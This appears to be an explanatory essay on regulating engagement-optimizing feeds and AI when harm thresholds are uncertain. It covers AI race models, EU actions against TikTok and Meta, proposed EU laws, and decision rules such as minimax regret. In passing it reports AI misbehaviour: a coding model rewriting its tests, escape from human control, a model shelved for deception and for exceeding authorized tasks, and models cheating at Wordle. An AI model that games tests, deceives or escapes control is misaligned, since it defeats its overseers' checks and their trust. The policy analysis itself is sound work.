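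### One product's threshold or the whole market's?

A threshold can apply to one product or to a whole market. If users abandon a single feed in disgust, its owner loses business and rivals may gain those users. If a scandal leads people to distrust every feed, all the companies lose business.

Suppose a company's future profits are worth €30 million. Making its feed more compulsive would earn €1 million immediately but create a 5% chance of a collapse that wipes out those profits. With a private threshold, the expected loss is €1.5 million, so the company should hold back regardless of what its rivals do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses this kind of private risk in a simulated AI race, where unsafe development is faster but endangers only the winnings of the company that chooses it.

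Suppose that ten such companies share the market, and that a collapse caused by any one of them would ruin all ten. If the other nine hold back, the calculation is the same as before and the tenth should hold back too. If the other nine push ahead, the market has only a 63% chance of surviving what they do. Pushing ahead then has an expected cost to the tenth company of €0.95 million, less than the €1 million it earns, so it should push ahead as well. With all ten pushing ahead, the chance of collapse is 40%.

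Restraint depends on what companies expect of one another when a threshold is shared, but not when it is private. Even a private threshold leaves a company free to ignore harm to users that doesn't reduce its profits. A coding model that starts rewriting its tests has crossed a mostly private threshold, since customers can switch to another model. A system that escaped human control would cross a shared one, since it could be a disaster for every developer.

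### A race between two developers

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies interested only in profit would slow down without government intervention.

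In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve. Once the more advanced company passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits. The companies can race at full speed or *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as the safety threshold. If the risk above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

> racing is stable, lasting pacing is not: yearly risk < (1 − g)(α − β)
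>
> pacing is stable, racing is not: yearly risk > (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed. α is the yearly rate at which a company's own full-speed progress raises its profit, and β is the yearly rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With illustrative values of 0.5 for g, 0.4 for α and 0.3 for β, the cutoffs are 5% and 20% a year. Between these cutoffs, either outcome can sustain itself. Both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

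Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose the companies discount future profits at 20% a year. With a disaster risk of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can last only if companies discover each other's progress within about 2.4 years. With a risk of 6%, that limit falls to about five months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long discovery takes. Requiring companies to disclose the capabilities of unreleased models could therefore help sustain pacing.

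*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that a leading country can gain from a moratorium if a catastrophe would be harmful enough. The harm must be greater when the leader is more likely to lose the race. However, the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know where the safety threshold is, which is a major advantage over real companies.

### Can a declared limit replace a known threshold?

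If a regulator can't locate the true threshold and declares a limit instead, companies still gain just as much by exceeding it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, in which countries recognised a 2°C limit on warming and then pledged emissions cuts too small to meet it. They contrast this with the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

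A penalty can create the sharp loss that an uncertain threshold does not. In the chip game with a range from 100 to 200, suppose a regulator requires every student to buy all 20 chips. If the others comply, a student who skips the ten expensive ones saves €10 and gives up €2 in returns and protection. A fine of more than €8 would then make skipping them a net loss, and a fine of more than €10 would do so whatever the others did. Both fines would work even if nobody knew where the threshold was.

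Weak enforcement can be worse than leaving people to their own judgement. Israel set a "red line" for the water level of Lake Kinneret, then repeatedly lowered it as the water approached it. *Effects of Threshold Uncertainty on Common-Pool Resources* (Adler Mandelbaum, 2015) imitated this with groups drawing tokens from a shared pool that stopped refilling below a threshold. The pool ran out sooner when policymakers kept changing the limit and enforced it inconsistently than when players acted on their own beliefs about the threshold.

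Companies would struggle to set a common limit themselves, because agreeing on one could expose them to antitrust claims. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on pace. Days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A limit set by law would not depend on an agreement between competitors.

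Disagreement over the right level weakens a voluntary limit. A company that thinks the limit is too strict sees little danger in exceeding it. One that thinks it is too loose may believe its rivals have already triggered a disaster, and so see no point in holding back. In the chip game, only 29% of students proposed the fully safe target of 200 when the threshold was uncertain, and 82% then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that disputes over whether someone has crossed a threshold can also block joint action. It notes that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders can't reliably check them.

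An enforced limit needs less agreement, because the penalty is the same whatever a company believes about the true threshold. But a limit in the middle of the plausible range could lead every company to a level with an even chance of disaster. The players in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment tended towards the middle on their own. Even among groups who knew the threshold was between $108 and $132, only 20% contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed safety. If the disaster would be bad enough to justify a stricter limit, a regulator should therefore set it at the safe end of the range.

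## Which approach do current rules take?

Most rules in force in 2026 are adaptive. They let companies optimize but require them to look for harm and correct it afterwards. The clearest precautionary rules are age limits and bans on certain features of children's feeds, which Australia has partly adopted and the EU has proposed. Rules for general-purpose AI models combine the two approaches, because a developer takes on extra duties once a model passes a set size or ability. Regulators and companies have mostly justified these rules by how serious the harm could be and who should have to prove it. They have offered little evidence on whether the harm grows gradually or suddenly.

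| Rule | What it limits | When it acts | Who has to prove what | Shape that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (in force) | No fixed quantity, but platforms must reduce the risks they find | Every year, and after an investigation | The regulator must show poor assessment or weak safeguards | Smooth and reversible |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Children's access, their time and some features of their feeds | Before a child uses the service | Providers must show that a service is safe for children | Thresholded, or hard to reverse |
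| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Manipulative interfaces, and addictive features that users can't turn off | When a company breaks a listed rule | The regulator must show the breach, but not the harm | Smooth, if users can judge their own losses |
| EU AI Act's compute threshold (in force) | Nothing directly, but it triggers extra duties | When training passes a set amount of computing | The developer must rebut a presumption of risk | Thresholded in compute |
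| Companies' capability thresholds (voluntary) | Use or release without extra safeguards | When a model reaches an ability, or soon will | The company mostly judges itself | Thresholded in capability |

### The Digital Services Act's yearly cycle

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess how their services, including their recommendation systems, could harm society or users' wellbeing. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check their work, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate. If the Commission suspects a breach, it issues preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. In a final decision, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly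 turnover.

The DSA doesn't cap how hard a feed may optimize watch time. That suits smooth divergence, as long as platforms measure the right things. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk report and found reasons to doubt that they do. TikTok gave all the risks from engagement a single set of ratings: harm was likely, its severity was medium-high, and the risk remaining after safeguards was medium.

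TikTok's main safeguard is to avoid showing a series of similar videos that are acceptable one at a time but may do harm when repeated. The company doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It supports its medium rating partly with figures on videos it removed, although this safeguard deals with videos that stay up. It also counts how many people use its feed controls, without showing that the controls help. TikTok could improve all these numbers without making any user better off, so they have the same weakness as watch time.

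Observers differ on what the Commission has to prove. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children* that regulators currently have to show that a platform is causing harm. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that they have to prove non-compliance. Dittmer's description fits the 2026 cases better, because the Commission accuses platforms of assessing risks badly and choosing weak safeguards, and it can show both without proving that a feature injured a particular person. Dittmer still thinks enforcement is slow, partly because the law never set clear standards for platforms to meet.

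### Addictive design

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly rewarding users with new videos fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission drew on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

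TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission considered the tools too easy to dismiss and the controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks (including at night) and adapt its recommendation system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker (2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

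The evidence in the Commission's announcement is compatible with either a threshold or a gradual change in the average across users. The announcement doesn't say how much scrolling it takes to switch a user to "autopilot", or compare users' wellbeing at different strengths of a feature. Even if each user switches suddenly, the average may change gradually, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model illustrates.

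In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. It objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, and found that Meta had done too little to reduce risks to the mental health of users, including children, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). As with TikTok, the Commission also faulted Meta's own risk assessment.

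### Rabbit holes

The findings of 6 November 2026 concern TikTok's proxy more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok's main feed recommends. The Commission thinks this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, to show that the harm came from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed didn't work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working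 after a while. Officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which is sensible because the tests are themselves only a proxy for harm.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, that would give more weight to the reflective side of the user. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works.

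A simple feedback model with invented numbers illustrates what the Commission describes. Suppose 2% of a feed's videos would be about sadness if the feed ignored the viewer's history, and each new batch also reflects the last one:

> next share = 2% + r × current share

The share settles at 2%/(1 − r), where r measures how strongly the feed responds to past viewing. It is 4% when r is 0.5, 10% when r is 0.8 and 40% when r is 0.95. The share rises faster as r increases but never jumps, and lowering r brings it back down. If real feeds behave like this, a regulator could manage exposure adaptively by asking TikTok to measure it at several settings. Dittmer reports an Amnesty International test in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream that included suicidal content in less than an hour. The test shows how fast exposure can grow for one account, but not how harm grows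 with exposure.

Changing a setting back also doesn't undo harm a user has already suffered. Martin recounts the case of a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Bloomberg had reported that he was in a control group, about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him, and companies need control groups to learn whether safeguards work. But an experiment that looks safe on average can still involve severe and permanent harm to some users.

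In mid-November, the TikTok findings were still preliminary, and the company had not formally responded to the latest ones. Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier DSA cases had taken a year or more after this stage. Officials had already spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. The Commission is also asking for several changes at once, and if TikTok made them all together for every user, nobody could tell which one had helped.

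### Limits that don't wait for proof

The DSA already requires platforms to protect minors, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on how to do so aren't binding. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that they suggest measures such as private accounts by default and recommendation systems that reduce children's exposure to harmful content. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the guidelines are the first regulatory framework to distinguish engagement signals, such as clicks, from preferences that users state.

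The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would turn much of this into fixed limits. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, describes the main ones:

- Children under 13 could not have social media accounts, and nobody under 15 could open one independently.
- Children aged 13 and 14 could use restricted accounts run through their parents' accounts, for up to an hour a day.
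- For everyone under 18, services could not use infinite scroll without stopping points, reward tricks or notifications during sleeping hours.
- AI chatbots and companions would be off by default for minors.

The proposal would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation. In 2025, members of the European Parliament had asked for a complete ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. Read literally, the word "solely" would allow a feed that gave 99% of the weight to watch time and 1% to stated preferences.

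These limits apply even if no one has shown that a particular feed harmed a particular child. The reasoning comes from an expert panel's report of July 2026. In *Child safety online*, the panel's co-chairs, Fegert and Melchior (2026), argue that age limits may be a necessary precaution until services "are shown to be safe", and that providers should bear the burden of proof. This argument doesn't depend on a measured threshold. It would be strongest if harm to a developing child were permanent or took years to appear.

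Fegert and Melchior also write that the harm from a feature can vary with a child's circumstances, and that children who already have mental health conditions may be especially vulnerable. If the threshold for harm differs from child to child, an age limit would cover some children who are not at risk and miss some older teenagers who are. The one-hour limit would be easiest to defend if harm rose sharply at some point beyond an hour. If harm rose steadily with time, a shorter or longer limit would be just as defensible.

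A company would have difficulty proving a service safe for children, because the best evidence would come from children using it. Companies could instead study older teenagers, run small trials with parents' consent or test feeds on simulated accounts, but each method would leave doubt about younger children. Ruling out harm that takes years to appear would also take years, so a temporary restriction could last a long time.

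The proposal is partly adaptive. Very large providers would have to submit compliance plans, outside auditors would review them, and the Commission could order improvements. The panel also wants age limits to be evaluated continuously, and it wants rules that regulators can extend to new features without new legislation. The industry objects partly to this flexibility. A representative of the trade association CCIA Europe told Smalley that the Commission was leaving critical technical standards to later decisions, so people would have to trust a system before knowing how it worked.

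Australia's ban shows that such a limit can be hard to evaluate. Smalley reports that researchers working for the Australian government found that 61% of children aged 12 to 15 could still access accounts on major platforms, so at most 39% had stopped. If stopping improved a child's wellbeing by one point, comparing all children before and after the ban would show an average gain of at most 0.39 points. Comparing children who left with those who stayed wouldn't solve this, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. UNICEF Australia's head of digital policy told Jahangir that it was too early to assess the ban. Some young people were glad to be off the platforms and others felt they had lost something important, but for most, little had changed.

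### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would also cover adults. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies it and the KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both were still proposals at the start of December. If the European Parliament and the member states approve the Digital Fairness Act, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

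The act would give users an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Each user would then decide how much optimization to accept, which makes sense if people can tell when a feature is making them worse off and turn it off in a reflective moment, but less sense if the feature impairs that judgement. The Commission itself criticised TikTok for relying on tools that users could easily dismiss. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

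The act is stricter about manipulative interfaces. It lists banned designs, and the Commission could extend the list without a new law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that any breach of the act's digital rules would count as unfair in itself, so a regulator would not have to show that it distorted consumers' choices. The act combines precautionary bans with an adaptive power to update them. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power and want it to cover the whole list of unfair practices, including offline ones.

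The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. That total helps show whether the act is worth its cost, but it can't show how steeply harm would rise if feeds became more compulsive.

### The case against acting on disputed evidence

Critics of restriction can point to research that finds only a small link between technology and wellbeing. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. This correlation doesn't show that technology caused even that much. The term "addictive" is also in dispute. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers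 were now testing whether it is the right word.

A small average effect is weaker evidence against restriction than it looks, because a few people could still be seriously harmed. Suppose 2% of adolescents use technology in a way that lowers their wellbeing by 0.45 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to the bottom third, and the rest are unharmed. That difference would also explain about 0.4% of the variation. The survey result is consistent with this situation, with slight harm to everyone, and with no harm and a misleading correlation. These possibilities call for different policies. Helping the vulnerable minority would suit the first, while a general limit would do little good in the last.

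Restrictions also have drawbacks that don't depend on the state of the science. Jahangir reports that more than 170 child-rights organisations warned the Commission that a blanket age limit could push children towards unregulated services. They asked for safer design on every service that children can reach. An EDRi adviser told Smalley that adults would have to prove their age too, which would be hardest for people without identity documents. The adviser also said that Greta Thunberg could not have launched her climate campaign without online services.

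Most of these objections apply to excluding children, not to changing the product. If a feed stops after 30 videos for all users, teenagers can still organise a protest on the platform, and nobody has to show a document to use it. The company can also remove the stop if a trial finds no benefit. Disputed evidence can justify a small, reversible change more easily than years of exclusion. Galissaire told Jahangir that safer design should cover everyone, because platforms otherwise have little commercial reason to redesign their products.

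### Thresholds for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption. Unless it succeeds, it has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations works as a way to choose which developers to inspect. That purpose doesn't require evidence that risk jumps at the threshold, so it can be useful even though compute tracks optimization pressure only loosely. Developers may still sell models above it, and the Commission can revise it as technology changes. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their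 access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting a model before it has caused harm would be precautionary, so the same law can support either approach.

AI developers have also set their own thresholds, promising stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment gives this idea some support, since only the more capable networks learned to block the ramp. But the experiment doesn't help locate the dangerous level for a commercial model. The companies also mostly choose the thresholds and judge the results themselves.

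One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take time to prepare. If a model's capability doubles every four months and new safeguards take four months to build, a company that waits until it observes the crossing won't have safeguards ready until its models are at twice the threshold. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and a company has some reason to stress how fast it is progressing in a filing for investors.

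According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

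The decision contrasts with the 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched despite some testers' doubts and then withdrew. A test before release protects users even if the developer doesn't know the shape of the curve, because it checks the finished model. It detects only failures that appear during testing, and the models that cheated at Wordle often played several games before cheating.

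## What should a regulator do when the shape is unknown?

A regulator who doesn't know whether divergence is smooth or thresholded should usually start with a moderate cap, agree in advance on what would tighten or loosen it, and spend money on making harm reversible. A moderate cap may not be the best choice for either shape, but it avoids the worst mistakes in both. The right level depends mostly on the size of the possible disaster. If the disaster is large enough, all the common decision rules lead to a ban or near-ban.

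### Choosing a cap

Take the invented feed with L, the size of the disaster, at 40. The best cap is 4 if the smooth world is real and 0 if the threshold world is real. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the world that turns out to be real. For a cap of x:

> regret in the smooth world = (4 − x)²
>
> expected regret in the threshold world = 0.4x²

A regulator who chooses 4 loses an expected 6.4 points if there is a threshold, while one who chooses 0, a ban, loses 16 points if there is no threshold. A ban is therefore the worse mistake here, even though the disaster is severe enough to justify one if there is a threshold.

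Three standard rules give three different caps. *Maximin* gives a cap of 0, which has the best worst-case outcome. *Minimax regret* makes the largest regret as small as possible, which gives a cap of about 2.45, where the regret is 2.4 in both worlds. A regulator who thinks the two worlds are equally likely can maximize the *expected value*, which gives a cap of about 2.86.

The order of the rules changes with the size of the disaster.

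| Size of the disaster, L | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Maximin gives the loosest cap when L is 0, despite its reputation for caution, because the threshold world is still the worse of the two and the best cap in that world is 5. Minimax regret is stricter than expected value when L is 40 and looser when L is 100. Even when L is 400, it permits a little optimization, because a complete ban would give up 16 points in the smooth world. When L is 8, the rules agree and the regulator doesn't need to know the shape.

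### What the rules leave out

Minimax regret ignores probability, so it gives a cap of 2.45 whether the threshold world has a 1% or a 99% chance of being real. Expected value uses the probability, but somebody has to supply it. With L at 40, the best cap is 3.8 if the threshold world has a 10% chance and 0.9 if it has a 90% chance, so two experts who disagree that much about the shape will also disagree about the cap.

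The answer can also depend on how the regulator divides up the possibilities. The cap of 2.45 comes from treating the threshold world as one world and averaging over every place the threshold could be. If the regulator instead treats each location as a separate world, the same minimax-regret rule leads to a ban. A cap of x gives up 40 − 4x points by stopping short if the threshold lies at 10, and loses 4x + 40 points compared with stopping in time if the threshold lies just below x. The worst regret is therefore smallest at a cap of 0. Neither method is obviously wrong, so a regulator who quotes a minimax-regret cap should say which one it used.

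None of these rules accounts for who gains and who loses, so a point of enjoyment for most viewers can cancel out a point of harm to a vulnerable minority. The rules also treat the cap as a single permanent decision, although a regulator can often change it after learning more.

### The dispute over precaution

People who argue about the precautionary principle often mean different things by it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that there are more than 20 definitions and concentrates on three. The weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that scientific doubt is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin, drops the reference to cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A super-strong version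 forbids the activity until science shows that the damage won't occur, which, read literally, is a stricter standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal trials.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that restriction carries risks too. A principle that forbids anything that might do serious harm would forbid both the feed and a ban on it, since the ban might deprive people of 16 points. Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because of loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than they enjoy gains. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, explains that this draws attention to the harm a new risk could do and away from the benefits that controls would prevent. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports a related criticism that the principle can paralyse decision-making, especially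 when officials use it for yes-or-no choices. The feed example supports this criticism, because with L at 40 a cap of 2.45 has a much smaller worst regret than either permitting 4 or banning the feed.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein with a requirement of proportionality. If a version of the precautionary principle justifies a restriction, it must not also condemn that restriction for the harm it might do. Among the restrictions that pass this test, regulators should prefer the less costly ones. Suppose the principle applies to any possible loss of 10 points or more. A ban on the feed then fails, because it could cause a loss of 16 points. If the principle applies only to permanent losses, the ban passes, because people can enjoy the feed again once the regulator lifts the ban. The requirement keeps the principle from contradicting itself, but much of the dispute is then about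 how to define harm, and the test helps little if the regulator chooses the definition after deciding on the ban.

Kaivanto argues that the weak precautionary principle is compatible with its supposed rival, the *innovation principle*, which European industry groups have promoted since 2013. In its weak form, the innovation principle requires regulators to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. Both principles therefore require regulators to account fully for two possible mistakes, restricting something safe and permitting something harmful. Kaivanto weighs these mistakes with signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong evidence must be before acting on it.

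Suppose a regulator must either permit an intensity of 4 or ban the feed, and that a study will produce a risk score. In repeated studies, the score would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in the smooth world and on d in the threshold world. A large d means that the study distinguishes the worlds well. In this case, Kaivanto's formula becomes:

> ban the feed if the score exceeds log(r)/d + d/2

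The ratio r is the expected loss from banning by mistake divided by the expected loss from permitting by mistake. With L at 400 and even odds, the loss is 16 from banning a smooth feed and about 150 from permitting a thresholded one, so r is about 0.11. If d is 0.5, the cutoff score is −4.2. Almost no study would produce a score that low, so the regulator should ban the feed without waiting for the result. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If d is 2, the cutoff is about −0.1. The study would then clear 45% of smooth feeds and only 1.7% of thresholded ones, so it is worth waiting for, and the light is amber. With L at 8, an intensity of 4 is the best choice whether the feed is smooth or thresholded, so the light is green.

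Poor science therefore makes waiting less useful, whichever mistake is worse. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarization. People who don't trust the science at all will go straight to red or green, depending on which mistake they think is worse. The two principles also stop being compatible once someone refuses to trade a value off at all, because one of the two mistakes then counts as infinitely bad. Kaivanto concedes that in practice interest groups would fight over every number in the formula.

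A regulator considering a restriction should weigh any new dangers it would create. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. Some of the replacements proved toxic in animal tests, and many cost more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The replacements also warm the climate, whereas CFCs had been roughly neutral because they destroyed ozone, which also traps heat. The phase-out may still have been justified, but its side effects show why a regulator who caps watch time should check what users and companies do instead.

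Economists since Arrow and Fisher in 1974 have noted that permitting too early can also lose the chance to decide later with better information. Suppose a one-year study could reveal the feed's shape without anyone running the feed. With L at 40 and even odds, setting the best cap today yields an average of 5.7 points a year, or 57 over ten years. Banning the feed for a year and then setting the cap at 4 or 0 yields nothing in the first year and an average of 8 points in each of the next nine, or 72 in total. The temporary ban yields more only because of the study, and a moratorium during which nobody learned anything would just lose a year of benefits.

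*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) proposes adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. For extreme risks, it recommends that regulators first specify the outcomes they fear and then use scenarios to prepare for them. It also warns that companies may react to a rule by evading it, so regulators should prepare both to prevent harm and to cope with it.

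This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't settle which risks count as extreme or how long the default should last. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing borders, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adopts the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem, since acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may let the harm happen. Xavier proposes sorting uses of AI partly by how easily people can reverse an error. Reversibility is a more practical test than the shape of the curve, because officials can often judge it before they have any measurements.

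### Testing a policy against many futures

*Robust decision making* starts from the policies instead of from a forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. An analysis goes through these steps:

1. People affected by the decision agree on their goals, the available policies and the uncertainties that matter.
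2. Analysts simulate each policy in a wide range of plausible futures.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures where a policy fails from those where it succeeds.
4. Everyone compares the trade-offs.
5. The analysts design a policy that avoids the failures they found, and test it in the same way.

We can do this by hand for the feed. Suppose the regulator is considering caps of 2 and 4, and will tolerate an expected regret of up to 6 points. There may be no threshold. If there is one, either it is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 10, or it is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 20. The feed cannot reach the upper half of the second range.

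| Future | Regret with a cap of 2 | Regret with a cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4 | 0 |
| Threshold up to 10, L = 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Threshold up to 10, L = 40 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Threshold up to 10, L = 100 | 13.6 | 30.4 |
| Threshold up to 20, L = 8 | 9.8 | 5 |
| Threshold up to 20, L = 40 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Threshold up to 20, L = 100 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The cap of 4 fails in three futures, all with a large disaster. The cap of 2 fails in two. It is too loose when a huge disaster could be close, and too strict when a small one is probably far away. Learning the size of the disaster would help the regulator choose a cap much more than learning that the curve has a threshold. Both caps succeed in some threshold futures, so knowing about the threshold would not settle the choice. A better policy might therefore start with a cap of 2, raise it if researchers find that the harm is easy to reverse, and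 lower it towards zero if they find that the harm is catastrophic and could be close.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tried this approach on a simulated lake that pollution could ruin, perhaps permanently, if it passed an unknown level. They compared expected value, the precautionary principle and three versions of robustness. The first version gives up some performance to depend less on assumptions, the second aims for acceptable results in as many futures as possible, and the third keeps options open. All three versions led to similar policies. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust policies may be better than optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from. A regulator choosing between only two policies may not have a robust option.

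McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, treat robustness as giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. With L at 40, tightening the feed's cap from 2.86 to 2.45 lowers the expected value at even odds by only 0.12 points, while reducing the expected loss in the threshold world from 3.3 to 2.4.

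The choice of decision rule sometimes hardly matters. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities for responding to AI crises, and most of the rules they tried produced nearly the same ranking. Coordinating institutions came near the top under most of them. If that result holds up, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. The choice of rule is also more likely to matter for a cap, which sacrifices something in every future where the danger isn't real, than for preparations that help in many crises.

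### Agreeing on actions in advance

Even a robust starting policy has to change as the world does, and *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* is a method for planning those changes in advance. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, trace part of its origin to the Netherlands, where planners had to revise their plans because of new climate scenarios. The planners responded by asking under what conditions a policy would stop working, regardless of when those conditions arrived.

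For a town behind a sea wall, planners first define success, such as no more than one flood in a century. They then work out how far the sea could rise before the present wall would fail that test, perhaps half a metre. Next they list further actions, such as building a higher wall that works up to one metre or moving houses inland, and work out when each would fail. They draw the possible sequences as a map, which shows whether an early choice closes off a later one. For example, a higher wall might attract new building and make a later retreat harder. Finally, they choose what to do now, what to monitor and what reading will trigger the next action.

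That reading is the *trigger*, and it has to come before the failure. Auckland Council, which uses the method for climate adaptation, describes agreeing on a trigger so that people can change course before they reach the threshold at which damage occurs. If a new wall takes ten years to build and the sea may rise by a centimetre a year, the trigger for replacing a wall that fails at 50 centimetres of sea-level rise should be no higher than 40.

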